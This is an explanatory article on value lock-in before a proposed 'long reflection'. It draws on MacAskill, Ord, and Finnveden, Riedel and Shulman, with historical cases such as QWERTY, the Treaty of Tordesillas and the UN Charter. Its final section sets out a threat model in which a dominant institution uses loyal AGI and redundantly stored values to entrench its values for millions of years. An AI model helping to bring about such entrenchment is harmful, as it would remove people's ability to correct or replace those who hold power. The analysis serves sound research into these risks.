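# Lock-in of Values and Institutions Before a Period of Reflection

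## The long reflection and the order of events it assumes

The long reflection is a proposed period in humanity's future, lasting centuries or far longer, in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what is of value before they take irreversible steps. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord popularized the idea between 2018 and 2020. The reflection would have to come before any event that settles humanity's values or who governs, because such an event would leave people little to decide. Writers on the subject call such an event lock-in, and several think advanced artificial intelligence could cause one within decades.

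### The proposal

MacAskill described the long reflection to Wiblin and Harris in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). His argument starts from moral error. Immanuel Kant was an early advocate of international cooperation, but he also ranked races by moral worth and thought that women had no place in civil society. MacAskill considers it extremely likely that people today are making mistakes just as bad, and a civilisation that spread to the stars before finding them would spread the mistakes too. So humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction to basically zero. Then perhaps 10 billion people, with far better technology and knowledge than we have, could spend 10,000 years debating what is of value before they settled other star systems or built civilisation in one particular way. MacAskill hopes that people with conflicting values could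 all support this common goal. He regards the delay as trivial because humanity may last for billions of years, and 10,000 years out of one billion is the same share as seven hours out of an eighty-year life.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made the long reflection the second phase of a three-phase strategy. *What is existential security?*, a commentary on the book, quotes the phases as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. Existential security is a state in which that risk is low and stays low.

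The second half of that definition matters because even a small constant risk adds up over many centuries. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, which is the length of MacAskill's debate. The chance of surviving the whole debate would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Ord's answer is a risk that keeps falling. If it starts at 1% and drops by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks of all future centuries add up to only 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90%, however many centuries pass. A long reflection therefore needs institutions that keep reducing the risk, not just a temporary drop in it.

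In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord explained to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris why safety should come first. Humanity would deal with the immediate dangers and set up safeguards against later ones, then decide how to use its resources, and only then use them, since it may be unable to revise what it does with the universe. Later generations can work out what the ideal world would be, but only people living during the dangerous period can secure the future. Ord thinks the reflection should reach conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than settle on whatever balance of power held when the political fighting stopped. If some moral disagreements can't be resolved, the aim becomes the best compromise available.

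Nobody has settled how long this should take. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, reproduces a list of proposals: centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Hilary Greaves and colleagues), thousands or millions of years (Wei Dai), and perhaps a million years (MacAskill). The last figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, an interview from the same year in which MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years. These figures are illustrative, not calculated. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the period could last as long as it needs to.

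The proposals all put safety first, reflection second and irreversible choice last. In Ord's version, humanity could act before finishing moral philosophy, but it would need enough confidence in the broad shape of its aims before each potentially irreversible step. The sequence still requires a stable period in which catastrophe is unlikely and nobody makes an irreversible choice of values or institutions. Ord presents this sequence as what humanity would do if it could act as one coordinated agent, and concedes that even approximating it in practice would be a real challenge. Critics such as the economist Robin Hanson reject the plan altogether.

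### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence, a long-standing idea in economics, means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) credits Brian Arthur with showing that early chance events can fix the course of a whole system, and Douglass North with extending the point to institutions, where inefficient arrangements persist because they are costly to change.

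Social scientists usually reserve "lock-in" for something stronger, though they differ over how strong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the term for the processes that make an established choice difficult to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses a stricter definition, under which path dependence may only make one later option harder to choose than another, while lock-in makes the alternatives effectively unavailable. Ord's definition in *The Precipice* is close to the strict one, since it refers to key aspects of a civilisation's future that are almost impossible to change.

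"Impossible" raises the question of who is supposed to be unable to make the change. Suppose that a society designs its successors to dislike a certain reform. The successors have every means of carrying it out, and they never will. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman saw cases of this kind as a reason to drop talk of ability and define lock-in by probability. Their definition, written in 2022, appears in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), and it has two parts. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if

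- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run; and
- after that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, in that far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

Human extinction meets both conditions. So would independent groups setting off to settle space in different directions, if they could never coordinate again.

For the uncertainty in this definition, Finnveden and colleagues have in mind the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Such an observer would still treat some things as random, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. Lock-in then requires a change in the world's own prospects. If anyone's uncertainty counted, a historian could lock in the future just by learning something new about its likely course.

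They worry most about global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside that set. They count lock-in even if it isn't permanent, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

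Under this definition, lock-in is not always a disaster, though people usually speak of it as one. A society that had reflected for ages and was now unlikely to change its mind would meet the definition as well as one that had rashly imposed its first guess, which Finnveden and colleagues list as one of the definition's drawbacks. On their account, a successful long reflection would itself end in something like lock-in. The long reflection therefore rules out only lock-in that comes too early. The later lock-in might happen gradually, as people became surer of their values over hundreds of years.

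### A worked example

Suppose that four world orders, A to D, each have a 25% chance of prevailing in the long run. Shannon's formula from information theory measures this uncertainty in bits by multiplying each probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and adding up the results. Four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. Now suppose one coalition gains a technological lead over its rivals. The table shows the effect of a slight lead and of a large one.

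| | A | B | C | D | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
| After a slight lead | 55% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 1.71 bits |
| After a large lead | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.42 bits |

In the last row, almost four fifths of the uncertainty is gone, but nothing has become permanent. Nobody has written a constitution that later generations cannot amend, the rivals still have their armies, and there is about a one in seventeen chance that an order other than A prevails. People could still begin a long reflection, but the outcome would already be largely decided.

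Most readers would call the last row lock-in and the middle row ordinary path dependence, but there is no exact threshold between them, because "notable" uncertainty and "non-trivial" probability are matters of judgement. This vagueness is one of MacAskill's reasons for preferring another term in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He calls the definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman the best he knows, and notes that, under it, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence.

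MacAskill's other reason is that the word's everyday meaning is misleading. "Lock-in" suggests a state with no way out, which excludes rulers who could change society but keep choosing not to, and he regards this as one of the central cases. Defining it as a state that very probably persists also works poorly. A loose reading of "persists" includes too much, while a strict one excludes a society that keeps changing within a narrow range, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. This definition also misses turning points. If the United States or China became dominant after the arrival of very powerful AI, the form of government might later change a great deal in either case, but which country had become dominant could still matter enormously.

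MacAskill therefore speaks of "persistent path-dependence" and sets three conditions for it:

1. The effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way.
2. It will last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long.
3. It predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

The third condition takes into account how good the outcomes are, which a count of bits leaves out. If all four world orders were equally good, the large lead would remove just as much uncertainty but make no difference to how well things go. MacAskill therefore makes his own forecast about value. He expects the variance in how good the future will be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of possible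 routes to lock-in, acknowledges that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps the older term "lock-in" because it is short and gets the point across.

### Values, institutions and holders of power

Discussions of lock-in often fail to distinguish three things that can become fixed. Values are what people, organisations or AI systems act to promote or protect. Institutions are the rules and bodies through which a society makes decisions, such as constitutions and courts. Holders of power are the particular people, groups or states in control. Any one of these can become fixed while the other two can still change.

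Values could be locked in even while institutions kept changing. If each generation could choose the moral outlook of the next, and chose its own, elections would still replace governments and countries could still redraft their constitutions, but every candidate and drafter would share the same morality. MacAskill describes a possibility like this and stresses that it requires no dictator. It would count as global value lock-in because that definition depends on which values powerful actors hold, not on who those actors are.

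An institution can also outlast any particular set of values. Finnveden and colleagues think a society could preserve certain goals for a very long time, including the goal of making its major decisions democratically. Under such a rule, voters could dismiss any official and change their minds about everything else. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill drew a comparison with the convention that wrote the US Constitution, saying that one can fix a process of deliberation that allows experiments and leave the outcome open. People who want a long reflection might well want something like this, because it would protect the conditions for debate without deciding the conclusions in advance.

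A dictator whom nobody can remove might still abolish every existing institution, adopt new moral views or decide to give up power. MacAskill therefore accepts that a world dictatorship would not make one particular future certain, but he thinks it would make entrenchment more likely and serious reflection less likely.

Of the three, MacAskill cares most about values, including values that contain a method for revising them. A group committed to changing its views only through open argument has fixed that rule, but nearly everything else it believes can still change. It is therefore incomplete to say that values are locked in without also saying whether the rules for revising them are fixed.

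### Where artificial intelligence comes in

The debate about early lock-in is largely about AI, and MacAskill's first sketch already imagined a reflecting society with vastly more intelligence than people have now. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden and colleagues base their case for very long-lasting lock-in on AI of roughly this level, and think the argument does not depend on anything more advanced. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds the best humans across all domains.

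An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress in AI, driven by AI systems that do AI research. MacAskill expects explosive technological development after AGI to produce many of the inventions relevant to lock-in within years or decades. He thinks the world could go quite suddenly from having a wide-open future to having one whose course seems clear.

An acute period is a short time when consequential, hard-to-reverse choices arrive faster than institutions can deliberate on them. AGI could produce one because computer hardware sends signals orders of magnitude faster than human neurons. Finnveden and colleagues reason that if wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion, people could live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. In a 2026 essay, MacAskill likewise expects that people will make decisions during the transition to superintelligence that could set the course of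 the future indefinitely. He suggests aiming during that time for "viatopia", a society able to steer itself towards a near-best outcome without yet knowing what that outcome is.

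## How early choices became hard to reverse in the past

Many arrangements that people now take for granted began with a hasty choice by a few people, or without anyone clearly choosing them. Economists explain their survival by increasing returns. Each step along a path makes the next one more attractive, so switching to something else gets harder over time. Many economic shocks fade instead, because people respond in ways that counteract them. When oil becomes expensive, for instance, people burn less and drill for more, and the price comes back down.

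### The urn and the market

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) introduced political scientists to increasing returns through the simplest model of the idea, the Pólya urn. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls always settles down, because one more ball hardly changes the share once the urn holds thousands. But nobody can predict at the start where it will settle, because every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

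Now suppose that nine of the first ten draws are red. This happens in one urn out of eleven, whereas a fair coin gives exactly nine heads in ten tosses only about 1% of the time. The urn now holds ten red balls and two blue ones. With *r* red and *b* blue balls, the final share of red has an expected value of *r*/(*r* + *b*) and a variance of *rb*/((*r* + *b*)²(*r* + *b* + 1)), so here the expected share is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Blue has only about a 0.6% chance of ending up with the majority.

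The same run of luck does almost nothing if it comes late:

| Balls in the urn | Expected final share of red | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue (the start) | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| 10 red, 2 blue (nine of the first ten draws are red) | 0.833 | 0.103 |
| 501 red, 501 blue (after 1,000 evenly split draws) | 0.500 | 0.016 |
| 510 red, 502 blue (nine of the next ten draws are red) | 0.504 | 0.016 |

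The urn can settle at any ratio, but some markets end up with only one product. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models such a market. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment. A technology's payoff rises with the number of people who have already adopted it.

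Suppose people who prefer technology A get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from technology B, people who prefer B get the reverse, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. At first everyone chooses the technology they prefer, and the gap in adopters between A and B varies at random. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its lead adds more than 2 to its relative payoff, which outweighs a newcomer's preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on. The same happens for B if it gets more than 20 ahead. One of these outcomes is certain to occur eventually, after about 440 adopters on average, but an observer who knew every payoff and preference could not predict which without also knowing the order in which people would arrive.

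The result also soon becomes hard to undo, because the subsidy needed to change the next adopter's choice grows with A's lead. When A is 100 adopters ahead, a government has to offer the next B-lover a subsidy of more than 8 to choose B. When A is 1,000 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 98. A small early subsidy could have moved the whole market to B, but the same subsidy a few years later would have no effect.

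Arthur concluded that a market of perfectly rational people can settle on the technology that serves them worse in the long run. His model assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and that adopters don't try to guess what later adopters will do. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), reports that rational guesses about later adopters can make lock-in more likely, since people join whichever side they expect to win. Economists were slow to accept the argument. Arthur took six years and 14 rewrites to get the paper published, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the first version. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page counts over 13,000 citations of the paper since then.

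Real technologies have increasing returns for several reasons. High set-up costs reward sticking with one option, and people get better at what they do often. Compatibility also matters. *Path Dependence*, an economic history reference article, gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway company when more connecting lines use it.

### The keyboard dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the standard example of an early choice that became hard to reverse. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) traced how the layout of an 1870s typewriter came to dominate the market. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying QWERTY machines. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched, even though David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within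 ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) re-examined the evidence that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better than QWERTY and found it weak. The Navy's tests were poorly controlled, and Dvorak, who served in the Navy as a time-and-motion expert, seems to have been involved in them. Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in 1956. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed about 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they trained further alongside ten typists who had stayed with QWERTY, the QWERTY typists improved faster.

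In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis made the general argument, which Pierson sets out and answers, that costly mistakes should be rare when people could have put them right. If a better option exists and people can recognise it, somebody can make money by moving the market over to it. For example, an inventor with a patent and access to investors can afford to lose money on early customers. Other mistakes look bad only in hindsight, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it unfair to call an outcome inefficient when everyone did the best they could with what they knew.

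Pierson grants that the argument has considerable merit where firms choose between products, but it has much less force for institutions. Nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital to collect the long-term gains from a better one. Markets also depend on institutions, such as property law, that somebody had to set up first. Pierson also thinks that unavoidable mistakes still matter for explaining why societies differ.

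Both sides agree that QWERTY stuck, but they dispute whether it is any worse than the alternatives. The keyboard is therefore good evidence that an early choice can persist, but not that its persistence did much harm. Advocates of a long reflection, though, worry mainly about the mistakes that Liebowitz and Margolis set aside, because an age's worst moral errors are likely to be ones that most of its members can't recognise. Kant's view of women's place in civil society, for example, was not simply the result of carelessly overlooking a well-known better view.

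### Why politics is harder to reverse

People's investments in an institution tie them to it because those investments continue to bring returns. A lawyer who has spent twenty years mastering a country's tax code earns a living from that knowledge, and a new code would wipe out its value. The new code might eventually be better for everyone, but people would have to make large new investments before they saw any benefit. People often attribute the persistence of institutions to "sunk costs", a term Pierson considers unfortunate because, to an economist, a sunk cost is gone whatever one does next and should not affect the decision. The skills people build up needn't be useful ones. Pierson cites the economist Douglass North's remark that people will invest in becoming good pirates where institutions reward piracy.

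The need to coordinate also makes early choices hard to reverse. A new political party is worth joining only if many others join it, and coming second in an election or a coup may be worth very little, so people back whichever side they expect to win. Organisations that survive the difficult early stage tend to last. Theda Skocpol, whose figures Pierson reports, identified 58 American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century.

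Arthur's model doesn't describe how political power works. Citizens can't opt out of a law the way an employee can leave a bad boss. People in authority can rewrite electoral rules or redirect public money to strengthen their own position, then use that strength to rewrite more rules. Over time, a small advantage can become a very large one. Pierson adds that the advantage also becomes harder to see, because opponents who expect to lose stop fighting openly. The absence of visible conflict in a country may therefore mean that one side won long ago.

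Bad choices are often harder to correct in politics than in markets. An inefficient government has few competitors, and it is often unclear which policy caused which result. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refused to use political capital on Social Security's long-term deficit because it was "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, so that their rivals can't undo the work after the next election, even when that also limits their own future choices.

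Governments sometimes force a switch that no market could manage. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system, though that change was fairly cheap and the main problem was getting everyone to switch together. Pierson also thinks no social arrangement is fixed forever. Change continues within limits until something erodes or overwhelms the forces that kept the arrangement in place.

### Critical junctures

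In Arthur's model, tiny, random early events decide the outcome. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A few chance encounters give one side a slight lead, and soon everybody drives on it. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, object that real traffic rules often came about differently. Paris officials introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then imposed it on Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and parts of Spain and Italy.

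Political scientists use the term "critical junctures" for the periods when such decisions matter most. Capoccia and Kelemen define them as periods that are short compared with what follows, and in which people's choices are substantially more likely than before or after to affect the outcome of interest. A decade can therefore be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later, but not for something that happens the next year. During these periods the usual constraints loosen, powerful people have more options than normal, and their choices then limit their successors.

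Under this definition, a period can be a critical juncture even if the old order survived, as long as reform was a real possibility. Capoccia and Kelemen want historians to study these near misses, because those who look only at upheavals will misjudge what caused them. A period can also be critical for one institution but not another, such as a country's party system but not its form of government.

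The definition separates how fast choices arrive in an acute period from how much depends on them. A hasty choice isn't important if the balance of power would have produced much the same result after years of debate. The partition of the Atlantic world in 1494 and the founding of the United Nations in 1945 are useful tests because in both cases a small group settled large questions without knowing facts that later mattered a great deal.

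### The Treaty of Tordesillas

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and that May Pope Alexander VI granted Ferdinand and Isabella the lands beyond a north–south line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands. John II of Portugal would not accept this. According to EBSCO's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the pope's mediation failed largely because he favoured Spain, and the two crowns began to negotiate directly. On 7 June 1494, about 15 months after Columbus's return, they agreed to move the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with Portugal taking the lands to the east and Spain those to the west.

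Six men negotiated the treaty, according to the text in Teaching Legal History's *Treaty of Tordesillas*. The Spanish monarchs sent their chief steward, their chief auditor and a doctor on their council. Portugal sent a lord, a magistrate and the lord's son, who was the country's chief inspector of weights and measures. No other European ruler was represented, and neither were the millions of people who lived in the lands under discussion.

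None of the delegates knew that a continent lay to the west, and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. The delegates had no reliable map and no good way of finding the line at sea, since the problem of measuring longitude from a ship was not solved until the eighteenth century. They knew they were short of facts and made some provisions for it. Within ten months, the two crowns were to send ships with pilots and astrologers from both countries to sail west together and agree on where the line ran. If it crossed any land, they were to put up a row of markers or towers. Spanish ships were exploring during the talks, so a special clause gave Portugal anything they found before 20 June in the first 250 leagues, and Spain anything they found in the remaining 120.

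The delegates took far less care to allow for changing their minds later. The line was to be a "perpetual mark and bound", which neither party nor its successors could ever remove. The delegates swore on the Gospels to keep the agreement and not to ask the pope to release them from the oath.

The joint survey never took place. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* points out that the parties had no agreed way to identify the exact meridian, and for much of the next three centuries the two countries argued over where the line ran. The indigenous peoples never recognised the treaty, and other European powers didn't think it bound them. Francis I of France asked to see the clause in "Adam's will" that shut him out, and the French, English and Dutch founded colonies in the Americas.

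Spain and Portugal roughly respected the 1494 division for a long time. In 1529 they extended it to the other side of the globe with the Treaty of Zaragoza, but Spain later colonised the Philippines, on the Portuguese side, and Portuguese settlers in South America pushed far west of the 1494 line. That line was meant to be perpetual, but after 256 years the two crowns gave up both lines in the 1750 Treaty of Madrid and largely let each side keep the land it occupied. They cancelled that treaty in 1761, after a war with the Guaraní people and local disputes, and fixed the border again in 1777.

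The treaty's effects have lasted longer. The pope's line, measured from the Cape Verde Islands, would have missed South America. The Portuguese delegates gained another 270 leagues, which gave Portugal a claim to the eastern bulge of a continent that no European is known to have seen by then. Today about 200 million people in Brazil speak Portuguese. By Capoccia and Kelemen's test, there is a good case that the choice of where to put the line was a critical juncture. But Portugal also ended up with a great deal of land on Spain's side of the line, which suggests that settlers mattered at least as much as the treaty. Portugal might have taken Brazil without it.

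### The United Nations Charter

Fifty countries signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, after a two-month conference. Most of them had little say in it. According to Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, a tentative study of the Charter as a precedent for international agreements on AI, the United States and Britain did most of the work before the conference opened. A US State Department committee under Leo Pasvolsky met 45 times in nine months and sent President Roosevelt a draft in March 1943. By the end of that year, the draft contained a small council with a great-power veto, a general assembly, a secretariat and a court. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on the outline at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, D.C., between August and October 1944. In San Francisco, these four could also block any amendment that smaller countries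 proposed.

Outsiders won some changes to the UN Charter. The State Department invited campaigning groups to San Francisco, excluding both isolationists and supporters of world government. The invited groups got education and human rights into the text, along with a formal role for non-governmental organisations, but had no success on the veto or security.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state. Except on procedural matters, any of its five permanent members can veto a decision: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, China and France. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think that some veto of this kind was close to inevitable. The US Congress had refused to join the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and made clear that it would insist on a veto this time, and the Soviet Union would have demanded whatever the Americans got. On this reading,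 the San Francisco conference was not a critical juncture for the veto. France's permanent seat was less inevitable. Churchill wanted a second European power to balance American influence, and the French needed persuading. France can still block a Security Council resolution today largely because of a British preference in the 1940s.

The UN Charter's drafters did not know several things that soon changed the institution. The first atomic test took place on 16 July 1945, twenty days after the signing. President Truman knew about the bomb, but most of the delegates did not, and the charter never mentions nuclear weapons. The drafters also expected the great powers to cooperate well enough to run a UN military force, but the Cold War left the committee meant to direct it effectively defunct by 1948. Few of them could have foreseen how quickly the European empires would break up and how many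 new states would join.

The UN Charter is very difficult to change because an amendment needs two thirds of the General Assembly and the consent of every permanent member of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore veto the loss of its own veto. This is a clear example of Pierson's point about power, since the amendment rule protects the states that the Charter already favours. Member states were due to consider a conference to review the Charter in 1955, but it never met. They have amended the Charter only five times, all between 1965 and 1973, to make room for the larger membership. The Security Council grew from 11 members to 15, but the permanent five kept their seats and their vetoes.

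Much about the United Nations has changed without any amendment to its Charter. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members, but the Council soon stopped counting an abstention as a veto. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing instead of the one in Taipei, and Russia took over the Soviet seat when the Soviet Union collapsed. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund became more important than much of the Charter's economic programme. The veto has so far survived the end of the wartime alliance that created it, the replacement of two of the governments that first held it, and the loss of the British and French colonial empires.

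### Measuring persistence

Tordesillas and the Charter are famous partly because they lasted. Dozens of equally solemn agreements collapsed within a few years, so someone who studied only those that lasted would wrongly conclude that most agreements do. Economists have tried to avoid this bias by measuring the effects of past events across many places.

In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nathan Nunn (2008) used shipping records and documents giving the ethnic origins of enslaved people to estimate how many people traders took from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900. Nunn divided each estimate by the country's land area and compared the result with income per person in 2000. Countries that had lost more people relative to their land area were poorer, a century or more after the trades had ended. Doubling the number of people taken per square kilometre was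 associated with an income about 5% to 9% lower, depending on which other factors Nunn controlled for.

Places that were already poor or badly governed may have been easier to raid, which could also explain their poverty today. Against this, Nunn found that the parts of Africa that were most densely populated in 1400, usually a sign of prosperity, tended to lose more people. Nunn also used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, such as the plantations of the Americas, as a source of variation unrelated to its earlier wealth. Countries that were closer lost more people, and the estimates based on distance alone showed an even larger effect on income. The distance method works only if distance from those markets has no other influence on income today, which is difficult to prove.

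Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, raised a problem for the whole field. Neighbouring places resemble one another in climate, disease, trade and much else, so they don't count as independent evidence. Suppose a researcher has data on 50 countries that form ten clusters of five near-identical neighbours. The effective sample size is ten, and using 50 in the usual formula makes the standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A result that seems to lie four standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance, actually lies 1.8 away, which is not significant by the usual standard.

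Kelly took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map, as real geography does. In most cases, the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did. In the reverse test, the historical variables could often "explain" noise with high statistical significance. The impressive statistics in this literature therefore often prove much less than they seem to. The past may still have lasting effects, and Kelly's finding has little bearing on cases where historians can follow the mechanism through documents. The slave trades may well have made parts of Africa poorer for centuries, but how much poorer is far less certain than Nunn's figures suggest.

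### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are a better test in one respect, because historians can count the ones that ended as well as the ones that lasted. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) covers more than 900 constitutions written since 1789 and records when each one ended. It counts a change as an amendment if the people making it claimed to follow the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they didn't. Half of all constitutions had ended by about age 19, and only about a fifth reached 50. The median lifespan was therefore close to the 19-year limit that Thomas Jefferson once proposed for every constitution, so that no generation could bind the next.

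Constitutions seem to become only a little safer with age, if at all. If they faced the same risk every year, and half failed within 19 years, 16% would reach the age of 50. The real figure is only slightly higher, and even that difference may arise because the survivors come from more stable countries. A strong version of the increasing-returns story would predict a much larger effect, as people adapt to a constitution over time. The American constitution, in force since 1789, has lasted exceptionally long.

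Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are reasonably easy to amend, more detailed, and written with more groups taking part. Flexibility helps because people who can fix a constitution have less reason to replace it. Drafters who want a constitution to survive therefore have to let later generations change some of it, and one that has survived for two centuries may no longer mean what its drafters intended.

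A short-lived constitution can have lasting effects, just as Brazil kept speaking Portuguese after the Tordesillas line had gone. Early choices have shaped people's lives for centuries, yet almost none has been permanent. The main exceptions are losses, such as the death of a language that nobody had written down. Otherwise, change came from people the founders could not control, such as rival powers, settlers, newly independent states and the founders' own successors. If technologies removed those causes of change, this record would be a much poorer guide to the future.

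## AI-run institutions that could keep values unchanged

Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies unchanged forever, and none has succeeded. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), lists the reasons: rulers age and die, new generations replace old ones, governments can't see or control most of what happens, the weather changes or resources run low, leaders try to improve things, and other societies attack. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a similar list in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* and argue that AGI could remove most of these causes of change.

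Every ruler eventually dies, and the successor's views may differ. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most lose power in some other way first. Societies also change more slowly as new generations replace old ones, because children never quite adopt their parents' values. AI systems don't age, and a copy has the same values as the original.

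Rulers also depend on soldiers, police and officials, who have wishes of their own. Many coups succeed because the army starts them or stands aside. A regime that used loyal AI systems in place of these people would no longer have to worry about them changing their minds.

New technology has often favoured new values. Farming brought large groups of people together and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. AGI would at first add to this upheaval by speeding up invention. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that a new invention is very unlikely to let a powerless faction defeat a coalition that is already dominant and has as many loyal AI systems as it wants.

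Rival societies are harder to remove than other causes of change. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it, and the Allies defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause of change technology is least likely to end, although a single power might win, or the great powers might agree to leave each other alone.

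### The claim

Finnveden and colleagues start from what they call a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic superiority, and leave aside how it got there. They argue that it could use AGI to pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. To do so, it would have to store a detailed specification of the values, build AI systems that act on them, prevent those systems from drifting from them, and withstand disasters and enemies.

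They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution that they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would end up with similar values anyway after enough thought. They consider the first and last steps of their argument solid and the middle two less certain. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by stagnating completely. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and a civilisation might then meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long.

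### Storing the values

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) attributes the survival of some religious and political institutions partly to key texts, such as scriptures and constitutions, that people could copy unchanged. But a text contains very little of what its writers thought. Nobody can now work out, for example, what the Bible's writers would have said about dilemmas created by new technologies.

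Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind instead, such as a detailed computer emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Such a mind could interpret a ban on certain weapons, a rule that all major decisions must be democratic, or an instruction to do whatever a particular group would have wanted.

Computer memory develops random errors, but redundancy almost eliminates them. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, the average bit would flip between three and four times, making a single copy of the data meaningless. If the institution kept three copies of every bit and reset all three to the majority value each day, a one-petabyte file (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would pick up fewer than a million wrong bits over that time. With five copies, the chance of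 even one wrong bit would be about 0.003%.

To guard against larger accidents, such as a fire in a data centre, the institution would need to keep copies in different places. Suppose it has ten, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and it replaces lost copies at the end of every year. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten are lost in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a billion years, the chance of this happening is about one in 100 billion. Without the replacements, the last copy would be lost after about 290 years on average.

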